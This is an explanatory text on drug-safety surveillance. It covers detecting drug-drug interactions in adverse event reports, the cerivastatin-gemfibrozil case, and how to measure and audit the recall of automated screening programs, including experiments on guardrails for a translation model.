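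When the team screened the whole WHO database, 14,927 combinations of two drugs and an event had a lower limit above 0. One assessor spending an hour on each would need about eight years to review them. Several of the highest-ranked combinations had other explanations. One group came from 25 reports of squint after the same five drugs, and the duplicate check had narrowly failed to flag these reports. Another came from about 600 very similar reports on cerivastatin and gemfibrozil that a law firm had sent to a drug company. These reports described different patients, but they were not independent evidence because they came from the same source.

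### What a reader can add

A reader can first check whether the patient took the two drugs at the same time. The painkiller celecoxib and the antidepressant citalopram ranked very high on Omega for "drug abuse", with 51 reports. When Norén and colleagues read the original reports, they found that pharmacies had confused the brand names Celebrex and Celexa and given patients one drug in place of the other. There was no interaction, but the reports did reveal that the two names were dangerously similar.

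If the patient did take both, the order and dates matter most. *Plasmapheresis in a patient with rhabdomyolysis* describes an 82-year-old man who had taken simvastatin, another cholesterol-lowering drug, for many years. A month after he added gemfibrozil, he went into hospital with ten days of severe muscle pain. His level of creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle, was 41,368 units per litre, against an upper normal limit of 232. A reader can see that he had tolerated simvastatin for years and that gemfibrozil was new, which a count of reports naming both drugs would not show.

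Sometimes the drug a patient was already taking affects the level of the new one. In the first published case of rhabdomyolysis with cerivastatin and gemfibrozil, the patient had taken gemfibrozil for six months without apparent trouble before she started cerivastatin. A reader therefore needs a start date for every drug and should ask what changed shortly before the harm, including any dose increase.

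Dose and drug levels can then support or weaken the suspicion. The man with rhabdomyolysis was taking 80 mg of simvastatin, the top of its dose range, so a further rise in its blood level was more likely to do harm. A toxic blood level at an ordinary dose suggests that something is slowing the drug's removal, if the patient took no extra tablets and has no new kidney or liver disease. Sometimes the reported event is a raised drug level itself. Of 85 WHO reports naming both the heart drug digoxin and the antibiotic clarithromycin, 35 (41%) listed a raised drug level, compared with an expected 12%.

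Recovery is most informative when the doctor stops only one drug. If the patient improves after stopping the antibiotic while continuing digoxin at the same dose, digoxin alone is a less likely cause. Doctors treating a severe reaction often stop both drugs at once, which is good care but removes this evidence. Published research on how the body breaks down each drug can then help, since a shared enzyme gives the reader a specific explanation to test. The lack of a known mechanism is only weak evidence against an interaction, because the mechanism of a new interaction is often unknown at first.

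Missing details limit all of this work. *Drug-Drug Interactions Leading to Adverse Drug Reactions with Rivaroxaban* recommends following up a positive Omega by checking the time course, whether the patient recovered after stopping a drug, and other possible causes. However, VigiBase accepts reports without many of these details, and *Drug interactions with apixaban* notes that start and stop dates are often missing. *A Feasibility Study of Drug-Drug Interaction Signal Detection in Regular Pharmacovigilance* (Hult, Sartori and colleagues, 2020) also concluded that assessors need more detail on the timing of each drug and the event. If reviewers can ask only one follow-up question, asking for the start and stop dates of every medicine will often be the most useful.

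### The Drug Interaction Probability Scale

The Drug Interaction Probability Scale, which Horn, Hansten and Chan proposed in 2007, turns this kind of reading into a score. It is a specialised form of causality assessment, which means judging whether a drug caused an event. In the scale's terms, the precipitant is the drug that causes the change (gemfibrozil in the simvastatin case), and the object is the drug whose effect changes (simvastatin).

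Ten questions cover earlier credible reports, the known properties of each drug, timing, recovery after stopping the precipitant alone, return of the problem after restarting it, other causes, drug levels, other objective evidence and the effect of changing the precipitant's dose. Most answers add or subtract one point, and unknown answers score zero. Return of the problem after restarting the precipitant adds two points, and failure to recover after stopping it subtracts two. A total above 8 makes an interaction highly probable, 5 to 8 probable, 2 to 4 possible and below 2 doubtful.

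The man on simvastatin could score 6, which makes the interaction probable. He gets one point each for earlier reports of the interaction, the known properties of gemfibrozil, those of simvastatin, the timing, the lack of another obvious cause and the creatine kinase result. The questions on stopping, restarting, drug levels and dose changes add nothing if their answers are unknown.

The same history would score lower with two new drugs. It would lose a point for the lack of earlier reports instead of gaining one for having them, and the two questions on known properties would score zero. The total would fall to 2, the lowest score that still counts as possible, although the evidence from the patient was identical. This scoring is reasonable for a doctor judging one patient, because familiar explanations are more often correct. It is a poor way to rank reports when the aim is to find unknown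 interactions, so a reviewer should record the first three answers separately from the rest.

The scale works best when one drug clearly acts on the other. If two sedatives both contribute to a fall, the choice of which to call the precipitant and which the object may be arbitrary. Because missing answers score zero, a low total can mean that the evidence is against an interaction or that nobody collected the evidence. The reviewer should note how many questions had an answer.

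### Cerivastatin and gemfibrozil

Bayer launched cerivastatin in the United States on 18 February 1998. By 28 May it had received seven reports of rhabdomyolysis or a large rise in creatine kinase. Six appear to have come from the United States, and five of those six patients were also taking gemfibrozil. Treatment time was recorded for four of these five, and in all four the problem began within about four weeks. Psaty, Furberg and colleagues reconstructed this history in *Potential for Conflict of Interest* from published research and from company documents that became public in a lawsuit. Only about 1.5% of cerivastatin users took gemfibrozil. The researchers calculate that if the harm had nothing to do with the combination, at least five of the six patients would be taking gemfibrozil by chance about once in 220 million times.

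Omega did not yet exist, but five cases would have passed its threshold if the expected count was below about 1.4. A person reading the seven reports side by side would not have needed a formula to see the pattern. Lovastatin, an older drug of the same class, had taken a full year of sales to accumulate seven reports of rhabdomyolysis with gemfibrozil.

Bayer added rhabdomyolysis to the US label in July 1998, with advice that patients should generally avoid the combination. According to an internal safety summary from March 1999, the "overwhelming majority" of reports involved gemfibrozil. The first published case appeared in April, and the label gained a stronger warning in May. Bayer did not announce that doctors must not prescribe the two drugs together until December 1999, more than 18 months after the first cluster. Norén and colleagues write that this ban existed from the drug's introduction,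 which does not match the US dates.

The ban had little visible effect. Patients taking both drugs made up 20 of 32 confirmed cases of rhabdomyolysis between March and August 1999, 91 of 130 in the six months around the announcement, and 34 of 55 between March and July 2000.

In December 1999 a company committee also recommended a study of the drug levels. Its minutes from April 2001 recorded that gemfibrozil had increased the body's exposure to cerivastatin two- to sevenfold. Psaty and colleagues argue that a three-day study could have tested the suspicion within weeks of the first reports. Independent researchers published such a study of ten people in 2002. On average, gemfibrozil made a 0.3 mg dose act like 1.7 mg, more than twice the highest dose ever approved. The body breaks down cerivastatin partly with an enzyme called CYP2C8, which gemfibrozil blocks.

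Cerivastatin was dangerous even without gemfibrozil, the drug it interacted with. Of 387 reports of rhabdomyolysis with cerivastatin that the FDA received between October 1997 and December 2000, 187 did not mention gemfibrozil or a related drug. An internal analysis of reports up to May 2000 put the reporting rate for cerivastatin without gemfibrozil at 20 times that for atorvastatin, a competing drug. With gemfibrozil, the ratio was 855, although this figure rests on a single atorvastatin case. Reviewers who blamed only the combination would have missed the harm from cerivastatin alone. Bayer withdrew the drug from the US market on 8 August 2001. *Withdrawal of cerivastatin from the world market* (Furberg and Pitt, 2001) reports 52 deaths attributed to rhabdomyolysis.

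The dates and case counts are well documented, but the account of the company's conduct comes from one side of a dispute. KFF Health News' *FDA Responds to JAMA Studies on Cholesterol Drug Baycol, Reviews Records* reports that Psaty was an expert witness for plaintiffs suing Bayer, and Relias Media's *Pharmacology Watch* mentions the company's rebuttal in the same issue of the journal. Psaty and colleagues acknowledge that trial exhibits may give an incomplete picture.

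### Performance on known interactions

To test a screening method, researchers need a reference set, a list of drug pairs and events that includes both known interactions and pairs with no evidence of one. *A reference set of clinically relevant adverse drug-drug interactions* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) presents CRESCENDDI, a public set that covers 454 drugs and 179 events. The 2023 study by Kontsioti's team matched 4,455 of CRESCENDDI's positive examples and 4,544 of its negative ones to FDA reports from 2004 to 2018, then tested Omega and two other methods on matched examples.

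The results were poor. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen true interaction above a randomly chosen negative example. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Omega scored 0.60. The Interaction Signal Score, which is based on a different statistical model, scored 0.54, and a simple additive regression scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. As far as the researchers know, Omega and the Interaction Signal Score are two of the main methods routinely used to detect interactions.

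Grouping related event terms, a possible remedy for small counts, reduced Omega's score to 0.54 in this test. All three methods scored 0.07 to 0.10 higher when the test included only events on a European list of serious conditions that drugs often cause. A vendor could therefore make a method look better or worse by choosing which events to include, so a buyer should ask for the list of test events.

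Even the full set is an imperfect guide to unknown interactions. Doctors avoid many dangerous combinations once they know of them, which may leave few reports, while publicity can increase reports. CRESCENDDI has no dates showing when each interaction became known, so the researchers could not test whether a method would have detected an interaction before it was known. The test used roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, and precision would be far lower in a real database, where true interactions are rare.

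Omega does better in simulations. *A Simulation-based Comparison of Drug-drug Interaction Signal Detection Methods* compared six methods and found that Omega and one based on the chi-square statistic performed best. But this only shows that Omega does well relative to the other methods on artificial data. Real reports omit drugs, contain wrong codes and reflect prescribing habits, and a simulation may not reproduce these features.

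Adding pharmacology to the statistics has improved results more clearly. Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Drug-Drug Interactions in Spontaneous Reports Utilizing Signal Detection and Biological Plausibility*, combined a new statistical model with data on how drugs work. Data linking the drugs' biological targets to the event raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.722. Data on the enzymes that process the drugs raised it from 0.580 to 0.673, and data on the proteins that carry drugs into and out of cells raised it from 0.568 to 0.653. These gains probably overstate the benefit for new discoveries, because experts often recognise an interaction partly through the same pharmacology. A model that ranks plausible pairs higher would have helped with cerivastatin, since gemfibrozil was already under suspicion with a related drug. It would help less with a pair whose mechanism nobody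 has described, where the dates and the patient's recovery may be a reader's only evidence.

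## Estimate how many rare cases the system misses

Suppose a program screens 1,000,000 reports, and 0.1% of them are critical, meaning that a medical assessor needs to see them. The program's recall is 95%. Its specificity, the share of non-critical reports that it correctly sets aside, is 98%.

| | Critical | Not critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Set aside | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
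| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 4.5%, so assessors read about 22 flagged reports for each critical one. The 50 critical reports the system missed are among the 979,070 set aside, or about 1 in 19,600.

In real use, assessors who read every flagged report learn only the numbers in the top row of the table. They don't know how many critical reports the program set aside, so they cannot calculate recall. An organisation can estimate recall before it starts using the program by running it on reports that people have already labelled. During use, the organisation can check reports that the program set aside.

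### Test sets when critical reports are scarce

The simplest way to build a test set is to have experts label randomly chosen reports, but this takes a lot of labeling because only about 1 in 1,000 reports is critical. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 10 critical reports. If the program found 9 of the 10, its true recall could be anything from about 56% to nearly 100%. Estimating a recall of 95% to within three percentage points takes about 200 critical reports, so experts would have to label about 200,000 reports.

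The numbers are far worse for duplicate reports. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2025) call random sampling intractable in *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*, the preprint of their vigiMatch study. Their new program found only one true duplicate in every 380 million random pairs of drug reports.

Developers therefore usually enrich the test set with positives (examples that belong to the class) that they found another way, such as through a keyword search, an older program or a list of known cases. This makes labelling practical, but it can distort both precision and recall.

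Precision suffers because the mix of reports changes. Suppose a test set contains 500 critical reports and 500 others. With the same recall and specificity as before, the program flags 475 critical reports and 10 others, a precision of 98%. On live reports the same program has a precision of 4.5%. A buyer can convert one figure into the other with this formula:

Precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

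The estimate of live precision is only as accurate as the estimate of specificity. With ten false alarms among 500 reports, specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 96.4% to 99.0%, which puts live precision between 2.5% and 9%. A safer way to estimate precision is to run the program on ordinary reports and have someone read a random sample of those it flags.

Measured recall depends on how the developers found their positives. If they searched for the word "hospital", the test set will not contain the daughter's message that "they kept Mum in for nine days". The program may miss every such message and still score well. Adding more positives from the same search does not correct this, though it makes the estimate look more precise.

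Norén, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, warn about both problems, which they describe as an unrealistic class balance and a lack of difficult positive examples. Their advice covers hand-written rules, trained classifiers and large language models limited to fixed categories, and includes a checklist for organisations that buy or develop such programs. They recommend looking first at how the developers framed the problem and built the test set, then at statistics that take prevalence into account, at robustness, and at how the program fits into people's work.

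A buyer can ask a vendor where each positive in the test set came from, what share of the set was positive, and whether recall falls for some countries, languages or report formats. The buyer can also ask how many flagged reports its staff will have to read each day.

Norén and colleagues also propose structured case-level examination, in which people systematically read individual cases to complement the statistics. Recall treats every miss equally, so someone has to read the misses to tell whether they were trivial or dangerous. They apply this advice to three programs, which find pregnancy reports, duplicates and personal names. Norén helped develop at least two of the programs, so they illustrate the method well but don't test it independently.

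### What three evaluations measured

The pregnancy program uses rules written by experts to retrieve reports from VigiBase. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Pregnancy algorithm* describes an evaluation on about 8,000 hand-labelled reports. Recall was 75% overall but 91% for reports sent in E2B, the standard electronic format, so it must have been below 75% for the other reports. It is reasonable to expect 91% recall at a company that receives only E2B reports, but not at a national centre that still converts older records.

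To measure precision, the evaluators ran the program on 30,000 random reports. It flagged 344, of which 316 were pregnancy cases, a precision of 92%. The random sample kept the natural mix of reports, which avoids the problem of enrichment, and people had to judge only the 344 flagged reports. But this design gives no direct information about how many pregnancy cases were among the other 29,656.

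Barrett and colleagues also measured precision and recall separately. For precision, they fed random pairs to each version of vigiMatch until it had flagged 100, which took 20.5 billion pairs for the new drug model and 3.2 billion for the vaccine model. A doctor then judged each flagged pair. A second person also labelled them, and the two agreed only moderately well, with a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The "true" answers in a test set therefore depend partly on judgement, which limits how exactly anyone can state recall.

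Comparing the two versions on the same stream of pairs also gave some evidence about recall, although nobody knew the total number of duplicates. The new drug model found 2.63 true duplicates per billion pairs and the old one found 1.85, so the new model probably misses fewer. But these rates come from only 54 and 41 duplicates, so chance could explain part of the difference.

To measure recall, Barrett and colleagues used lists of confirmed duplicates from the FDA and from regulators and monitoring centres in Spain, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Many pairs on the European lists were easy to detect because they carried an identifier linking one report to an earlier transmission of the same case, which the new program uses as a clue. Only about 65,000 pairs in VigiBase have such a link, so the researchers measured recall again without this clue. The new drug model still did better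 than the old one on every list.

One of the two FDA lists has a similar weakness. The FDA's own duplicate-detection software found its 555 pairs and a reviewer confirmed them, so the list leaves out any duplicates the software missed. The other list has only 131 pairs, but it is the better test of difficult cases because safety reviewers examined whole case series to compile it. Two people labelled the reports and a third settled disagreements.

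A buyer who asks only for a program's average precision can also miss a failure in one group of reports. The old program's worldwide precision was 41%, but in one African country with 19,042 reports, it flagged 42,933 pairs as duplicates, and the doctor who checked 15 of them found no duplicates. Removing all the suspected duplicates would have deleted 5,679 reports, or 30% of the country's data. The new program flagged 409 pairs there, and 6 of the 15 that the doctor checked were real duplicates.

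The third program, described in *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* (Meldau, Bista and colleagues, 2024), masks people's names so that organisations can share the text of reports. The researchers trained it partly on reports to the UK's Yellow Card scheme. Names were so rare in those reports that the researchers used software to search for likely examples. Of the 467 narratives they chose for training, 299 (64%) contained a name. They drew 5,042 narratives at random for the test, and only 71 (1.4%) contained one.

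The test narratives contained 179 names or parts of names, counting each surname or set of initials separately. The program masked 155 of them, a recall of 87%. It also masked 127 of about 263,000 other words, a false-alarm rate of only 0.05%. Precision was still just 55% because names were so rare. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would have been about 96% on text with the same proportion of names as the Yellow Card training narratives.

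The results also show that easy positives in a test set can inflate measured recall. The program caught 94% of names longer than three characters but only 75% of shorter ones, which were often initials. The software that searched for likely training examples started from a list of common names and had trouble finding initials. If the researchers had built the test set the same way, they would have measured a recall closer to 94%. Recall also depended on the training data. It was 66% on Yellow Card reports when the program had been trained only on American hospital records, and all of the later improvement came from short names.

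A specialist then read the errors, following guidelines the team had written in advance. The program had left at least one name visible in 13 narratives. In one, the name alone could identify someone, and in two more it could do so when combined with other details. The other ten were unlikely to identify anyone, and some of the "names" were doubtful, such as "Person A".

The same specialist checked whether the program had masked medical information by mistake. He first read the masked text and judged whether something relevant seemed to be missing, then looked at the hidden words. About one narrative in 160 had lost clinically relevant information. This could be the more serious error for drug safety, since the hidden word might be the name of a disease.

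Reading the errors also helps an organisation decide which trade-off to accept. Adding hand-written rules to the name program caught two more names, one of them a surname, but also masked about 320 more ordinary words. Norén and colleagues recommend performance targets that reflect such trade-offs. A target of 90% recall is arbitrary until someone has decided how many more false alarms to accept for each extra case found.

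### Audit the reports that the system set aside

A test before deployment cannot cover later changes in the reports, so organisations also need to check the program in use. The direct method is a random audit, in which experts read a sample of the reports the program set aside. In the million-report example, a sample of 3,000 would contain 0.15 misses on average (3,000 × 50 / 979,070), and about 86 in 100 such samples would contain none.

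A clean audit does put a limit on the number of misses. Let p be the share of set-aside reports that are misses. The chance that one random report is not a miss is 1 − p, and the chance that n random reports include no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean audit would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

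n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an audit of 3,000 reports finds no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%. Among 979,070 set-aside reports, that allows up to about 979 misses. With 950 critical reports found and 979 missed, recall would be 49%. The audit result is therefore consistent with missing one critical report in 20 or about half of them.

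Larger audits narrow the range slowly.

| Reports audited | Average misses in the sample, if 50 exist | Chance of a clean audit, if 50 exist | Misses still possible after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.15 | 86% | 979 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 60% | 294 |
| 30,000 | 1.5 | 21% | 98 |
| 58,700 | 3.0 | 5% | 50 |

At five minutes per report, the largest of these audits would take one person nearly three years. It would probably find at least one miss, because a sample of that size contains three on average. The limits assume that the auditor recognises every critical report. If auditors overlook one in five, the limit after a clean audit of 3,000 reports rises from 979 to about 1,220.

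If auditors find one miss among the 3,000, the best single estimate rises to 326 misses in total, with a plausible range of about 17 to 1,550. That range is too wide for the estimate to be of much use, but the missed report is valuable because someone can read it and work out why the program set it aside.

Small audits work better when misses are common. The pregnancy program found 316 cases in 30,000 reports. If its recall on those reports was 75%, it missed about 105 cases, or one in every 280 set-aside reports, and an audit of 3,000 would include about 11. A small audit can also reveal a severe drop in performance. If the program in the million-report example actually missed 979 critical reports, a sample of 3,000 set-aside reports would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

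### Other ways to estimate the misses

Auditors can sample more heavily where they expect misses. Suppose 20,000 of the set-aside reports have a warning sign, such as a long narrative with only one coded event, and these contain 30 of the 50 misses. Reading 2,000 of them and 1,000 of the others would turn up about three misses on average, compared with 0.15 from 3,000 reports chosen at random. Because the auditors read one in ten of the reports with a warning sign, each miss found there would count as ten, so three would give an estimate of 30 for that group.

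This estimate is unbiased as long as every report has a known chance of selection. Finding more misses per hour through risk-based sampling depends on a stronger assumption, that the warning signs mark the reports that go wrong. If they don't, the auditors have spent most of their time on the wrong reports. Concentrating on one group also makes it harder to prove that few misses are left. The sample of the remaining 959,070 reports is now only 1,000, and even if it contains no misses, the rule of three still allows up to 2,877 in that group.

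Another method borrows from wildlife biology. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of a later catch carries marks. In a safety database, two searches of the same reports play the part of the two catches. The searchers can be two people, or a program and a person. If one search finds A critical reports, the other finds B, and both find M of the same ones, then:

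Estimated total = A × B / M

Suppose the program finds 950 critical reports. A second search finds 400, of which the program had found 380. The estimated total is 950 × 400 / 380 = 1,000, so the program missed about 50. The second search found 20 of those, which leaves about 30 unknown. This formula would be of little use to two readers double-checking a random sample of 3,000 set-aside reports, because the sample would usually contain no critical reports. The formula works only on material that contains a reasonable number of them.

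Capture-recapture assumes that the two searches fail independently, so reports missed by one are no harder than average for the other. But reports with strange wording are often hard for both. The assumption can be tested with the name-redaction study, because the true number of names was known. The published percentages imply that the trained program found 155 names, the hand-written rules found 46, and both found 44. The formula gives a total of 162, which would mean that the trained program missed only 7 names. It actually missed 24, including 18 short names that the rules also missed.

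A low estimate from this method is therefore weak reassurance. The second search should work as differently as possible from the first, for example by starting from laboratory values if the program relies on wording. Even then, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

Organisations can also insert known critical test reports, say 100, into the incoming stream and count how many the program flags. If it flags 95, its recall is probably between about 89% and 98%. If it has also found 950 real critical reports, it has probably missed between roughly 15 and 120, a much narrower range than 3,000 random audits can give.

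The narrow range depends on the planted reports resembling the real critical ones, including the difficult ones. Staff who invent a case know which facts are important and tend to state them clearly, which makes the case easier to catch. If they copy old cases that the program caught, its score will be even higher and less informative. Rewritten versions of past misses make a harder test, though staff can't plant a syndrome that nobody has imagined. The organisation also has to mark planted cases securely and remove them before anyone counts reports or sends them to a regulator. Otherwise, three test reports of liver failure with a new drug could raise a false alarm.

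Once regulators confirm that a medicine causes a harm, investigators can also return to the earlier reports and see which ones the program set aside. This requires the date each harm was recognised, which the drug-interaction reference set CRESCENDDI lacked. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026) gives these dates for side effects listed in EU product information. It covers 17,763 versions of the product information for 1,513 products, from October 1995 to December 2025, and contains 125,026 drug-event associations.

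A team could take a harm that was added to the product information in 2021, run the current program on reports from 2018 to 2020, and count the relevant reports it misses. This assumes that harms somebody eventually recognised are similar to those still undiscovered. That is doubtful, because if every system misses a whole class of reports, the harm they describe may never reach a product label. The results also arrive years late. A language model may also have been trained on the label, which contains the answer to the test.

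Planted cases and random audits work well together because staff choose the planted cases but not the audited ones. If a program flags 95% of planted cases but auditors keep finding real cases it missed, the planted cases were probably too easy to detect.

### Decide whether to read more or less

CIOMS accepts a staged reduction in checking, but this depends on the choice of indicator. Overall accuracy is unsuitable because it would barely change if the program stopped finding critical reports. In the million-report example, it would fall only from 98.0% to 97.9%.

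The better indicator is the upper bound on missed critical reports. Before seeing any results, the organisation decides how many misses it could tolerate, and it reads less only when the bound falls below that number. If it could tolerate 100 misses among the 979,070 set-aside reports, it would need a random sample of about 29,400 with no misses. Auditors reading 2,500 reports a month could reach that size in a year. Finding a miss would raise the bound and postpone the reduction in reading.

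Monthly samples can be added together only if the program and the reports stay much the same. The count must restart with a new version of the program, and may need to restart with a new reporting app. CIOMS advises organisations to review their approach at regular intervals and whenever the system's performance changes. Some random auditing should therefore continue after human review is reduced, because without it organisations can't measure how well the system performs on the reports it sets aside.

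How many misses are tolerable depends on what happens to the reports the program sets aside. CIOMS describes an FDA proposal to judge a model's risk by how much its output influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The program's influence is high if its answer alone determines that nobody reads a report, and lower if a coder still reads the narrative a week later. CIOMS also names settings that call for more caution, including new substances, clinical-trial cases and public health emergencies. Lighter review could be justified for a painkiller that has been on sale for decades without being justified for a vaccine that millions of people will receive within a month.

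Much less evidence is needed to justify reading more reports. One critical miss is enough reason to search for others like it, but doubling the random audit is usually the wrong way to do so. In the million-report example, increasing the sample from 3,000 to 6,000 reports would raise the average number of misses in it from 0.15 to 0.31. If the missed report was a handwritten letter, and such letters make up one report in 5,000, the million reports include only about 200 of them, which one person could read in two or three days.

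Some failures have no such narrow boundary. Suppose auditors find several reports that the program classed as non-serious although the patients had nearly died, and the reports share no format, language or drug. The organisation could then have people read every report classed as non-serious until it has corrected the fault. They would recover the missed reports, except any they misjudged themselves, and the organisation would have a count instead of an estimate. At five minutes per report, a company with 8,000 non-serious reports a year would need about 670 hours of reading. The 435,085 non-serious reports that EudraVigilance received in 2025 would need about 20 people working full time for a year.

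The decision to stop reading every report should also rest on evidence. The corrected program should flag the reports that exposed the fault, but it may do so only because the developers used those reports to correct it. A fairer test is to have the new version classify new reports while people still read all of them. If it catches all 60 serious reports that people identify in that period, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% on its miss rate for such reports. To lower that limit to 1%, people would have to keep reading until they had identified about 300 serious reports, with the program missing none.

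## Choose which reports a person reads

Most organisations cannot read every report for long, so they need a routing rule that sends some reports to a person and leaves the rest to the software. Each possible rule selects reports by a different warning sign and misses a different kind of report.

| A person reads | What the rule catches | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report | Any error that a reader can recognise | Staff time on every report | Readers overlook things too |
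| Reports of listed events | A single report of a known grave event | Reading cases with an ordinary explanation | The code is wrong or the event is not on the list |
| Reports on which the model has low confidence | Ambiguous or conflicting wording | Reading difficult but unimportant reports | The model is confident and wrong |
| Unfamiliar input | New formats, languages and sources | Reading irrelevant documents | A new harm arrives in an ordinary report |
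| Reports on which two models disagree | Errors that only one model makes | A second system and more false alarms | Both models make the same error |
| Reports that a model predicts will need review | Reports like those that assessors chose before | Thousands of labelled reports | Assessors overlooked that kind of report before |
| The highest-ranked drug-event pairs | Well-documented patterns | An assessment of each pair | The evidence is early, thin or local |

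An organisation can combine rules and read any report that at least one rule selects. Each rule can add to the reading time, so the organisation should know what each one contributes. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) advises organisations to monitor the components of a signal detection system separately as well as the system as a whole.

### Read every report

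The Dutch monitoring centre Lareb comes close to this. Its assessors, mostly doctors and pharmacists, review most incoming reports by hand, which Lareb's *Triage individual case safety reports using prediction model* describes as very labour-intensive. Most of the centre's signals still come from this reading, according to Lieber, Gosselt and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing for automated triage and prioritization*. This is good evidence that people find signals by reading, but it doesn't show that they find more per hour than another method would, because the centre puts so much of its effort into reading.

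Whether others can copy Lareb depends on how many reports they receive. The 49,928 reports in Lieber and colleagues' data, which exclude vaccines, arrived over about 37 months. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 110 hours a month, less than one full-time job. At the same rate, the reports that EudraVigilance received in 2025 would occupy more than 80 people all year. Researchers also disagree about how much a human check improves accuracy.

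### Always read certain events

The EMA keeps a list of designated medical events, which EMA's *Signal management* defines as conditions that are inherently serious and often medicine-related. Acute liver failure is one example. The agency and the member states use the list to pick out reports that deserve attention regardless of the statistics. The list matters most when reports are few, because reviewers can use it to select even the first report of a drug-event pair, which disproportionality analysis cannot flag from only one or two reports.

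The list has only about 60 terms, so it takes little work to apply. A wider list of important medical events has more than 7,000, and the EMA's guideline recommends it as a filter for statistical results. A longer list misses fewer events but brings back the workload that the organisation wanted to avoid.

A list of this kind depends on correct codes, so an organisation should also search the narratives for the listed conditions. The EMA's list leaves out problems specific to one product and conditions that are common in the general population. An organisation would therefore need another rule to detect a painkiller that caused heart attacks, or a syndrome like practolol's, which had no term to code it under.

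The practical benefit is uncertain. Signals about designated events have taken roughly ten years from the first report to become public, about as long as other signals, but this comparison cannot show how long they would have taken without the list.

### Read the reports that make the model hesitate

A classifier usually gives a probability with its answer. It might call one report non-serious with a probability of 0.98 and another with a probability of 0.55. If the organisation sends every report below a cut-off of 0.90 to a person, that person would read only the second. The organisation can set the cut-off to match the hours it has for review.

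Suppose a program is confident about 90,000 of 100,000 reports and wrong on 0.5% of them, which makes 450 errors. It is less confident about the other 10,000 and wrong on 10% of them, which makes 1,000 errors. If staff read only those 10,000 reports, they would see 69% of the errors. Whether that is enough depends on which errors are among the 450 they would miss.

Errors made with high confidence are likely to include some of the worst. A model's confidence drops when it detects evidence for two different answers, but if it fails to recognise a clue, its confidence in the obvious answer stays high. For example, an e-mail that mostly describes nausea might also say "They kept Mum in for nine days". A model that doesn't recognise this as a hospital stay will treat the e-mail like thousands of non-serious reports about nausea. Raising the confidence cut-off hardly helps, because the model may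 give a probability of 0.99 that the report is non-serious. Nobody later in the process has a reason to check the report again.

The tone of a generated answer is no better a guide. *Confident but unsupported*, which audits language models on liver injury caused by drugs, points out that fluent answers can look decisive when the evidence is weak. A model without access to the records may even count missing evidence as reassuring.

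### The guardrail experiments

Hakim, Painter and colleagues tested a measure of model confidence alongside two other checks in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024). *Scientific Reports* published the work in July 2025 as *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance*. GSK funded the study, supplied the data and employed most of the researchers.

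The task was to turn Japanese case reports, which mix coded fields and free text, into English narratives for safety staff. The team used 131,037 reports in four languages, 58,855 of them Japanese, and added 40,000 general translation examples. They trained three models, but only mt5-xl learned the task well enough to use.

Safety experts then judged 210 of its translations against versions that bilingual specialists had checked. Two experts assessed each case independently, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. The experts rated 73 translations (35%) as clinically accurate. In the preprint's table of errors, 127 translations (60%) had errors in the drug name or other drug information, 135 (64%) had wrong dates or times, and 149 (71%) had a wrong or missing event or outcome. The preprint's text gives slightly lower percentages for all three.

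In an earlier pilot, an expert had found 16 of 20 translations acceptable overall. The pilot asked a different question, but anyone who had used it to decide how much to read would have been unpleasantly surprised by the later results. Human translation was not a perfect standard either, as the bilingual specialists judged only 125 of the contractor's 210 existing translations correct.

The drug-name check searches the source and the translation for names in GSK's drug dictionary and flags any drug that appears in only one of the two texts, treating a brand name and its generic name as the same drug. A flagged case leaves automatic processing and goes to correction or to a person. In 20 randomly chosen cases, the check caught every drug name that the reviewers had marked as invented. Because the sample was so small, the check could still miss an invented name in up to about 14% of cases.

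Some misspelled names did get through. If the model spelled a drug correctly in one sentence and wrongly in the next, the check matched the correct spelling to the source and ignored the wrong one because it wasn't in the dictionary. Comparing names also cannot detect errors in what the text says about a drug. The translation could describe methotrexate as a daily tablet, or swap the suspected drug with the patient's other medicine, and every name would still match. Hakim and colleagues acknowledge that misreading the result of stopping or restarting a drug is another error that should never happen, and that they have not yet built a check for it.

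The same comparison worked less well for adverse events. Many events had no match even in the human translations, perhaps because event terms contain more everyday words than drug names do. If staff read every case with an unmatched event, they might have to read most of the cases.

**Uncertainty about words.** As the model writes, it gives each possible next word or part of a word a probability, p. The check measures how widely the model spreads these probabilities, using a quantity called entropy:

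Entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

The entropy is 1 bit if two words are equally likely, and 0.08 bits if one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. The researchers averaged the entropy over each translation and expected bad translations to have higher entropy.

Hakim and colleagues found that clinically accurate translations had higher entropy than inaccurate ones, and the results for drug errors were in the same direction. Sending the least certain translations to reviewers would therefore have given them a disproportionate number of accurate ones. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been more confident where it was more likely to be wrong. Another possible reason is that entropy measures uncertainty over wording. A model may give similar probabilities to "stomach ache" and "abdominal pain", both correct, but a high probability to a stock phrase about recovery when the patient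 died.

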